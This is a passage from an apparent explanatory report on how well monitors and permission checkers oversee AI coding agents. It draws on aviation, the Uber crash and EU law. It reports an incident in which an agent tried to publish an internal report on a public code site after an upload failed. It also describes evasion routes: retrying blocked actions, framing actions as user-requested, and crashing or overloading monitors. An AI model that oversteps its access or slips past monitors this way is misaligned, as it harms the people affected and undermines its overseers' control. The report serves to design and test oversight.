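|---|---|---|
| Missed by both | 100 | 110 |
| Caught only by the tester | 16 | 6 |
| Caught by at least one | 953 (90.5%) | 943 (89.6%) |

The ten extra joint misses are most of what the testers could have added to the checker's catches. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the checker also caught (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116), where a second check was most needed.

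A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the 1,053 cases were independent. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, one or two that looked harmless to everyone could explain the whole pattern.

For any two safeguards with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

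where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if they are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for pairs of language models. They also point out that the result can never exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. In Anthropic's experiment *ρ* is only 0.09, which looks negligible. But with miss rates as unequal as 86% and 11%, it couldn't have been higher than 0.14.

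Correlation between two safeguards' misses causes the largest proportional increase in harmful actions that get past both when both safeguards are good. If each misses 1% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both would miss one in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.3, both would miss about 31 in 10,000.

The correlation often has an identifiable source. A *common-cause failure* is one cause that disables several safeguards at once, such as a crashed server that runs them all. If it happens with probability *c*, and the safeguards otherwise fail independently with probabilities *a* and *b*, then both fail with probability

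*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a* × *b*.

Suppose two safeguards each fail independently 1% of the time, and the server they share fails 0.1% of the time. Both safeguards then fail together about 0.11% of the time, and the server causes about nine-tenths of those failures. Adding a third safeguard on the same server would only lower the figure to 0.1001%, so the money would be better spent on a second server.

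Extra copies don't help against a mistake in the design. According to *GURU* (2026), the main concern about common-cause failure in digital controls for nuclear plants is a software fault that every identical copy shares, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives the same reason for backing up AI components with different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

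### Errors that AI models share

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that using a second company's model to check the first, in order to get a different design, helps less than one would expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to share errors, and so were accurate models, even from different companies. A designer who picks the two best models available may therefore get two with similar blind spots.

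Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. Some of these items may have been ambiguous, since the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, but ambiguous cases are also where a company would most want a second opinion.

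Majority voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when only one was right, the vote usually went against it. Letting any one checker block an action would preserve a lone correct objection, but every checker's mistaken objections would also block actions.

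Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They used readouts of the models' internal activations to judge whether each model accepted a claim as true. With one type of readout, mixing families lowered the correlation between paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family. Accuracy varied so much between models that it mattered more than family.

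Researchers have detected some shared errors without knowing the right answers by giving two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The method misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

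None of these studies tested permission checkers, whose errors may overlap more or less than the errors in the studies. Assuming that their errors are independent without measuring them would still be risky. A second safeguard is less likely to fail at the same time as the first if it works in a different way, such as a spending limit that the bank enforces or a backup that the agent can't reach.

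### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

People and machines can also fail from the same cause, as two airliner crashes showed. The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In unusual situations, such as near a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to correct this. When a sensor reported a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

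The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes both accidents. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. After the crew retracted the wing flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots raised it using switches on the control wheel. About five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It later did this more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew didn't fully counter the last few commands, and all 189 people on board died.

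On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the sensors' readings differed by 59 degrees. The crew discussed the switches that disconnect the electric motor moving the tail, and apparently used them. But the nose was still being forced down, and they had to keep pulling on the column. The recorder shows that the pilots gave brief electric commands about half a minute before the crash, which suggests they had reconnected the motor. MCAS acted once more, and all 157 people on board died.

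The FAA (2020) identified three faults in the design that made each other worse. MCAS depended on a single sensor, it reset and could act again after the pilots used their switches, and each command moved the tail by a further fixed amount with no limit on the total. When a person repeatedly reverses the same command, that is good evidence that the command is wrong, but MCAS started afresh after each reversal.

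During development, Boeing rated the hazard of an unwanted activation "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately. Its simulator tests moved the tail without simulating a faulty sensor. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The fault that produced the wrong command therefore also made it harder for the pilots, whom Boeing had relied on as a separate safeguard, to work out what was happening.

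On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew met the same fault, disconnected the motor and flew on by hand. But a safety case is weak if it depends on every crew responding as well as the best one. The design wasn't the only cause of the accident. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and according to the FAA's review, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor.

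The FAA added a requirement that safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. Comparing two sensors can't reveal which one is wrong, so shutting off is the only sensible response when they disagree, and it is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without MCAS.

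### A simple controller behind a complex one

The changes to MCAS limit the damage it can do when it is wrong. *Run-time assurance* applies the same idea to any controller that engineers can't fully verify, including a person. A monitor watches the controller and hands control to a simpler backup before the system enters a state it can't recover from. Auto GCAS is one example. The best-known general version is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed.

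*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is simple enough to prove correct.

1. The fast program sorts the list in a confined space, where it can reorder the items but can't add, remove or change any.
2. A small verified program checks that the result is in order.
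3. If the result is wrong, or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is, because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one.

In a physical system, the monitor can check whether the backup could still recover after a command, even though it may be impossible to check whether the command is the best one. This is stricter than checking whether the system is safe now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent a crash. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range where the simpler one could keep it stable.

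For the guarantee to hold, engineers have to prove that:

- every action passes through the monitor, with no other route to the controls;
- the monitor never allows an action from which the backup couldn't recover;
- the backup works from any state in which it might have to take over, and starts in time;
- a fault in the complex controller can't corrupt the monitor or the backup.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, turned similar conditions into a bound. Let *ε* be the greatest chance, at any step, that the set of actions the monitor would allow includes an unsafe one. Let *η* be the chance that the backup's own guarantee fails. Over *T* steps, the probability of a safety violation is at most

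*T* × *ε* + *η*.

The complex controller doesn't appear in this formula, so its developers could replace it with a new model, or even a hostile one, without repeating the safety argument. That would be useful for AI agents, since companies replace their models every few months.

### Why the proof is hard for software agents

*ε* covers everything the monitor *would* allow, including actions that nobody has proposed yet. An aircraft's monitor can calculate which manoeuvres leave enough room to pull up, but a coding agent can write any command, and a language-model checker would almost certainly allow some harmful one. So *ε* is close to 1 for such a checker, which makes the bound uninformative.

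A low miss rate on individual actions is not enough, because an agent can try again. Wan and colleagues show that if a checker wrongly allows 5% of unsafe actions, and its errors are independent, an agent that makes ten different unsafe attempts has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. With 50 attempts, the chance is 92%. At the 11% miss rate from Anthropic's experiment, an agent would have about a 30% chance of getting at least one of three attempts through. The agent doesn't need to be malicious, since developers tell it to look for another way after a block. The risk from repeated attempts is a good reason for the limits on refusals in Claude Code and Codex.

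Missing information also limits a checker. Suppose two situations look identical to it, but it should block the action in one and allow it in the other. If it blocks a fraction *b* of actions in both situations, its miss rate is 1 − *b* and its false-block rate is *b*, so the two add up to 100% however good the checker is. Wan and colleagues prove a more general version for situations that look similar but not identical. When Yang and colleagues tested three coding agents' checkers on requests that didn't state their scope, the two rates added up to 91%, 103% and 111%, about what we would expect if the checkers couldn't tell the cases apart.

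Even writing down the forbidden states is difficult. In *Human–AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) imagine a child asking a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot suggests getting a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. The advice was harmless when given, and no designer could list every hazard of this kind. Bajcsy and Fisac hope that AI models could learn to predict such outcomes, but those predictions would also need checking. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a way to check changes that agents make to cloud systems, and acknowledges that the method's judgments about meaning can only be probabilistic.

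Coding agents also have no general backup action comparable to an aircraft levelling its wings and pulling up. An improvised backup can be worse than the original problem. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but the checker blocked it.

Simplex can still protect the parts of a software system that have clear limits, such as spending, restoring a snapshot as the backup where possible. The language model then has to judge only the actions these limits can't settle.

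### Failing closed and failing open

When the monitor stops working, the system can *fail closed* (block the action) or *fail open* (let it proceed). The choice depends partly on how likely harm must be before blocking is better than allowing. Without the monitor's verdict, the only evidence about an ordinary action is how often such actions are harmful.

In the earlier example, one in 1,000 checked actions was harmful. That is below the threshold of 1 in 601, so failing open would cost less for an ordinary action. The threshold for deleting a customer database was below 1 in 50,000, so the system should fail closed for that action.

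This calculation assumes that the monitor fails at random. If an attacker can make it fail, harmful actions will be more common during an outage than at other times, and a system that fails open gives the attacker a reason to cause one. If the system fails closed instead, an attacker or an overloaded server can halt everyone's work at once.

When a monitor fails, allowing every action and blocking every action can both be unsafe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. If a gate on an insulin pump loses its glucose readings, allowing any dose is dangerous, but so is withholding insulin for hours. The gate could instead sound an alarm and hold the pump at a background rate that a clinician set in advance. Systems like these need a safe mode that works without the monitor, and the designers have to build and test it before anything goes wrong.

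The right response can differ between actions in the same system. For a coding agent, it might look like this:

| Action | If the checker doesn't answer |
|---|---|
| Read a project file | Proceed and log it |
| Edit a file under version control | Proceed, and review it later |
| Delete something that has no backup | Wait for the checker or a person |
| Send data outside the company | Block |
| Continue a half-finished database conversion | Follow a prepared script to the next safe stopping point |

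### Heartbeats and timeouts

A gate that must approve each action before it runs is easy to make fail-safe, because if the gate crashes, the action doesn't run. This is harder for alarms and take-over agents. Auto GCAS, for example, does nothing on almost every flight, so its inactivity could mean that all is well or that it has failed. A monitor of this kind should send a *heartbeat*, a signal at regular intervals that shows it is running. If the signal stops, a simple timer on separate hardware raises an alarm or starts the safe mode.

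The heartbeat interval has to suit how quickly the agent can cause harm. If the timer waits for three missed signals at five-second intervals, an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour can complete about four unmonitored actions before the timer triggers. A heartbeat shows only that the monitor is running. To check that the monitor still detects danger, the system can occasionally send it a harmless test case that it should block.

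A *timeout* limits how long the system waits for an answer. It must leave enough time for the backup to work. If harm will occur in ten seconds and the backup needs four, the system can wait at most six. Designers should also record timeouts separately from refusals, as OpenAI does for Codex, because a timeout is evidence about how the monitor is working, not about the action it was reviewing.

### Limits the agent can't waive

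Some limits should hold whatever the monitor decides. Anthropic's checker keeps certain blocks, called *hard denies*, in place whatever the user says. A user who wants to send a secret outside the company has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. OpenAI sets requirements that its own staff can't override, including which kinds of sandbox they may use and which websites the agent may never contact.

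Some of these limits are more dependable than others. A hard deny stops the user from overriding the checker, but it still relies on a language model to recognise that a command would leak a secret. A network filter blocks listed websites without relying on a model's judgement, so persuasion can't get a listed site through, but it doesn't block unlisted sites. Using both is worthwhile because they are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

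Fixed limits only work if the task agent can't change them, so it shouldn't be able to edit the monitor's rules, delete its log, use its passwords or turn it off. The same precautions help against deliberate attack. An attacker may find it easier to disable a monitor than to fool it, by crashing it, overloading it, or triggering so many false alarms that people turn it off. Defenders should therefore investigate an unexplained outage as a possible attack, and restrict what the agent can do until the monitor is working again.

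Backups and delays still help when the agent, the monitor and the person have all made the same mistake, because they give people time to notice the harm. A system can keep deleted files for 30 days, delay large payments overnight, or release a change to a few users before everyone gets it. The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it, and somebody has to practise restoring it, because a backup can also fail without anyone noticing.

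## Who answers for a shared decision

Limits and backups reduce harm, but some harm will still occur, and somebody will have to answer for it. Responsibility is harder to assign when a person and a machine shared control. In one well-documented case, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake.

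### What happened in Tempe

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crossing, as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
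| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second. |
| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the software starts a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel. |

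The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had also restricted what the car could do in an emergency. It added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no signal that it had begun. After the delay, the car could brake hard only if braking within set limits would avoid the collision, not merely to soften the impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the car covered about 73 feet in its last 1.2 seconds, and that the hardest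 braking the road allowed would have stopped it in about 68. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so without the restrictions the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

The car had a second safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brake unit had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real benefit would probably have been smaller.

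The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. A police officer later spotted a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. A driver with a reaction time of 2.7 seconds, the average in the takeover studies, would have traveled about 250 feet before stopping. The officer was driving at only 5 miles per hour and knew what to look for, but the margin is large. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

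The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

Uber settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. No court decided how much of the responsibility was Uber's. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

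### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. But a machine that learns can act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so neither has enough control to deserve the blame, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Matthias concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover these cases, so a society that uses such machines has to accept the gap.

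Critics reply that people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. The owner of a dangerous dog can't predict whom it will bite, but is still responsible for letting it run loose.

The Tempe case doesn't show much of a gap in responsibility. Uber's engineers chose to delay the braking and to discard the tracking history, and both choices had foreseeable effects. A permission checker comes closer to showing one. Nobody at Anthropic decided that "clean up the PR" should count as permission to overwrite a colleague's work, and nobody could have predicted that particular mistake. But Anthropic had measured how often its checker goes wrong, so it knew some mistakes would occur. A maker can therefore answer for its product's error rate and for telling customers what that rate is. When harm occurs even though everyone acted reasonably, an agreement about who pays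 is more useful than a search for someone to blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the opposite problem, in which too much blame falls on one person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator was present and formally in charge, but many people may have made the design decisions over several years. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent.

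The main reply is that some operators could have prevented the harm. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible if they had the power to change the outcome, knew enough about the situation, and had control over their own actions. The operator in Tempe had a working brake pedal and would have known about the danger if she had been watching. Whether she had control over her own actions is harder to judge. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It is hard to blame anyone but the employer when an operator's mind wanders in such a dull job, but she chose to play a television show.

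So the operator was at fault, but she also took blame that belonged to others. Punishing her couldn't make the cars safer the way Uber's own changes did. After the crash, Uber had its software keep an object's tracking history after reclassifying it, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

An employer could create a crumple zone around a permission checker by adding one sentence to its staff handbook that makes developers responsible for everything their agents do. If the checker then approves a harmful command that the developer didn't know about and had no chance to stop, the developer is responsible, under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, at most for earlier choices, such as giving the agent access to a live database.

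### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that an automated system must meet for people to be really in control of it, even when nobody is operating it directly. Under the *tracking* condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Under the *tracing* condition, its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted that others might hold them responsible for its effects.

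A designer can test tracking in a monitoring agent by keeping the action the same and changing the reason for or against it. For example, the agent should approve deleting a folder when the user owns it and block the same command when a colleague owns it. Jing and colleagues ran this kind of test with active and revoked permissions. In ordinary use, though, the reason is often missing from the evidence, as it was in most of Yang and colleagues' out-of-scope cases. Whether an agent meets the tracking condition therefore depends partly on whether someone has told it the relevant reasons.

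Tracing is easy to satisfy on paper because it requires only one person, who could be an engineer at the supplier or a manager who once agreed to the settings. It is harder to satisfy if the organisation names the person beforehand and asks them to explain which harmful actions the checker tends to miss. That person could be a security lead who has read the error rates and chosen which actions the checker may approve, but can't be a user who has never heard of the checker.

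In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) argue that if an agent adapts its own behaviour without human involvement, people will probably stop understanding it well enough to judge it morally. For example, a checker that learned from its user's past approvals might pick up careless habits that nobody had chosen. Jonker and colleagues want people to make the final decision on any change to the system and the reasoning behind it to be logged. They illustrate their proposed framework with software that helps people negotiate, but don't report testing whether the framework improves control.

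### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for *high-risk* systems. It divides them between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Under the full wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these logs must help identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor how the system works.

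The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This last requirement is probably the weakest, since telling people to pay attention did not help those who watched Mackworth's clock.

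The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and report serious incidents. It must normally keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must also tell affected workers before using a high-risk system at work.

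These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a week beforehand without rewording the three articles. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment (Annex III of the Act), and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

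Many of the monitoring agents discussed so far fall outside these duties. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it can delete a database, and the Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws. An insulin pump's dosing algorithm probably would be high-risk. A gate on the pump might also be high-risk in its own right, because the amended Act defines a "safety component" to include a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to health. The gate would then need its own human oversight.

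### Whether software can meet a duty placed on people

On a strict reading of Article 14, a company can't use a monitoring agent to fulfil its duty of human oversight. The article requires oversight by natural persons, who must be able to override or disregard the system's output "in any particular situation". If an automated checker approves an action within seconds and nobody sees it, no person has had a real opportunity to override that decision.

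On a looser reading, the Act allows people to oversee a system through software. It lets providers build oversight measures into the system, requires these measures to be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, and leaves deployers free to organise their resources. It also requires that people be *able* to intervene, which does not mean they must approve every action. The Act states explicitly when people must check each result. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule would be unnecessary if Article 14 already required a person to approve everything.

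The looser reading seems better supported on whether a person must approve each action. But installing a checker isn't enough, because somebody still has to understand its limits, see what it has been doing and be able to stop it. If harm is irreversible and occurs within seconds, a person who reads the log the next morning can't prevent it, so even the looser reading may require a person to approve such actions. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying these articles, which may settle the question before a court has to.

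### A record of one intervention

After the Tempe crash, the operator told investigators that she had been monitoring the tablet that displayed the car's status. The tablet's data showed no interaction with it for the last 19 minutes of the trip, and a streaming company's records showed that a television show was playing. The car's data showed that braking had been suppressed, which nobody could have seen from outside. Investigators also compared Uber's data with recordings from Volvo's equipment and found them consistent. They could judge the operator and the company because they had records that neither could easily change.

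*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs leave out much of what investigators need. These logs usually record inputs, outputs, errors and software versions. But many serious failures happen because people were confused about who was doing what, or because someone failed to exercise oversight they were responsible for. A useful record must therefore include what people saw and did.

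Here is an invented record for a request to "clean up old branches":

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Clean up old branches", from the developer at 14:11 |
| Proposed action | Delete 14 named branches from the shared server (full command attached) |
| Evidence seen | The request, the command, and the server's list of who last changed each branch; three belong to colleagues |
| Evidence missing | Whether anyone is still using the branches |
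| Rule applied | Rule 7, version 12: don't delete shared branches unless the user has named them |
| Monitor's version | Checker model, instructions and settings, each with its version number |
| Decision | Blocked at 14:12:07, after 3 seconds |
| What the person saw | All 14 branch names, with the three belonging to colleagues marked |
| Override | At 14:15, the developer allowed the deletion of 11 branches and typed "mine, all merged" |
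| Result | 11 branches deleted, 3 kept; the server holds copies for 30 days |
| People responsible | The developer for the override, and the head of the platform team for rule 7 (both by name) |

The record should list missing evidence on its own line, so that investigators can tell whether a bad decision came from poor judgement or from missing facts. It should include version numbers, because a supplier may update the model between the decision and the investigation. Rerunning the case may give a different answer even with the right version, so the record should also keep the original reason for the decision.

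Approvals need records too, since most harm will come from actions the checker allowed. A company can keep a short entry for each routine approval and a full one for blocks, overrides and irreversible actions. The entries should leave out passwords and other secrets. Six months may be too short to keep the records if people could discover the harm later, for instance when the company needs a deleted file for its annual accounts. Employers could also misuse the records to rate staff, so the company should decide beforehand who may read them and for what purpose.

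### Dividing the duties

The record identifies the people involved in one decision. Before anything goes wrong, the organisations also need to agree on who does the work that makes those decisions reliable. One reasonable division would be:

| Party | Duties | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the monitor | Publish error rates and known weaknesses, announce updates that could change decisions, and provide logs and a way to stop the system | Design faults, and errors beyond what it disclosed |
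| Deploying organisation | Decide where to use the monitor, write its rules, give overseers training and time, keep the records, and suspend use when necessary | The access it granted, gaps in its rules, and workloads that make oversight impossible |
| Operator | State the limits of the task, answer the questions that reach a person, and report problems | Overrides and approvals, if the screen showed what was at stake |
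| Auditor | Check a sample of approvals as well as blocks, compare the monitor's log with other records, and report to someone who can stop the system | The quality of those checks |

Responsibility should match what each party is able and allowed to do, so how it is divided changes with the circumstances. The auditor should not work for the team that built the monitor or the team that wants its task finished.

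In Tempe, Uber both made and deployed the system, so nobody outside the company could refuse its braking design as a customer might have. The NTSB found that the company also lacked staff with backgrounds in safety management.

When the maker and deployer are separate companies, the deployer often depends on information that only the maker has. The amended AI Act partly addresses this. If a company builds another firm's AI model or tool into a high-risk system, the two must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the supplier will provide. A supplier that doesn't comply can be fined. Free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models.

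### When the supplier chooses the default

A supplier takes on a larger role when it makes automated approval the default, as Anthropic did with auto mode in August 2026. Many people will then use it without ever having decided to, whereas earlier users had chosen to turn it on.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) analyses AI agents using ideas that lawyers and economists developed for people who act on someone else's behalf. Three of the problems he describes apply to approval defaults, which he doesn't discuss.

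The first is unequal information. A human agent has a legal duty to tell the client facts that matter to the job. Kolt points out that it's hard to say what an AI agent "knows", so this duty is difficult to apply to the software. It is much easier to apply to the supplier, which has measured how often its checker fails and on what kinds of action. If the supplier decides on its users' behalf to rely on the checker, it should give them those figures in a form they are likely to see.

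Authority is also a problem, because instructions are almost always ambiguous. A human agent is legally expected to interpret them reasonably and sometimes to ask what the client meant. Whoever sets the checker's threshold decides how often users get such a question, and if the default is kept, the supplier has made that decision.

The law expects human agents to show their clients "single-minded loyalty." Kolt observes that for-profit companies build the most advanced AI agents, and that these agents don't show users such loyalty by default. A company that earns money when people use its agent has a reason to avoid interrupting the agent's work, and so to approve too many of its actions. The company also has a reason to prevent disasters that would drive customers away, but that reason is weaker when the harm falls on someone who isn't a customer. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring can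 keep up with the speed and scale of AI agents. An automated checker can, but a company that supplies both the agent and the checker has the same conflict of interest over both.

These points suggest that some responsibility moves to the supplier along with the choice. But users can still change the setting, and Anthropic's testers did far worse than its checker at stopping dangerous commands. If replacing a bad safeguard with a better one made a supplier liable for every miss, the supplier might keep the bad one and let users take the blame. A fairer rule would hold the supplier responsible for whether the checker performs as described and whether the default suits ordinary users. Users would remain responsible for what they ask for, the access they grant and the blocks they override.

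Advice in the documentation, such as Anthropic's recommendation that people review high-stakes production changes themselves, shouldn't change this division of responsibility much. A user who never chose the default may never have read that advice, and blaming them for ignoring it would create another crumple zone. The supplier could instead make the software stop and ask for human review before such a change. An employer that sets the default for its own staff takes over the supplier's responsibility for that choice, and should record who made it and what they knew about the checker's errors.

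## Testing a monitoring agent before and during use

A supplier can take responsibility for its monitor's error rates only if someone has measured them well. Testing is safest when it starts where mistakes do no harm and the monitor gains power to act only as the evidence builds up.

| Step | Stop if |
|---|---|
| 1. Define harm | Experts working separately often disagree about which example actions the monitor should block |
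| 2. Build test cases | There are too few harmful cases to tell an acceptable monitor from an unacceptable one |
| 3. Measure the agent alone | The miss rate or false-block rate could plausibly be above its limit |
| 4. Measure people and agent together | They do worse than the agent alone, or people can't respond in time |
| 5. Run it without power to act | It would have blocked too much needed work, or another log shows actions it never received |
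| 6. Grant limited authority | People start to bypass it, or nobody can quickly switch it off and undo its mistakes |
| 7. Keep measuring | A measure passes its limit, or the model, rules or tools change (go back to step 3) |

The organisation should write down its limits before it sees any results, because it will otherwise be tempted to settle for whatever the monitor achieved. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) includes acceptance criteria in its pre-deployment checklist. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes a staged protocol for agents that analyse satellite images in disasters. It fixes the stages but leaves the thresholds to whoever will use the system, which makes sense because misses and false blocks harm some organisations more than others.

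### Defining harm and building the cases

A monitor's miss rate depends heavily on what counts as harm. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories, such as leaking secrets, but 90.2% when they also counted categories such as deletion and data tampering. They thought most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block, which may be right, but the same reviewer's miss rate still rose from 0.7% to 9.8%.

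One solution is to weight mistakes by the harm they could do. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five permission systems by offering them actions that a task did or didn't need. An unneeded action counted 1 if it only read or drafted something of the user's own, and 27 if it was irreversible and affected other people or money. One of the systems, auto mode, allowed 54% of the unneeded actions when all counted equally, but 30% when they were weighted by harm. The other four allowed 8% to 13% by the weighted measure. But auto mode refused far fewer of the actions that a task was entitled to take, so a test with only harmful cases would have shown only its weakness.

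The definition should also say when a block comes too late. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) points out that a monitor can stop a risky change when the agent writes it, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it.

Each harmful test case should be paired with a closely matched harmless one, as in Wu and colleagues' tests of Caper. A test case also shouldn't make it look as if the user authorized the action being tested. When Sharma and colleagues put the instruction to take an action in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action they tried, presumably because the user appeared to have asked for it.

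Real harmful cases are scarce because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to capture and label it. Anthropic has only 52 overeager actions. All came from sessions where an employee refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards, so the set excludes harm that nobody noticed. Synthetic cases have a different bias, since they contain only what their designers thought of. It is best to use both and report the results separately.

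### How little 52 cases prove

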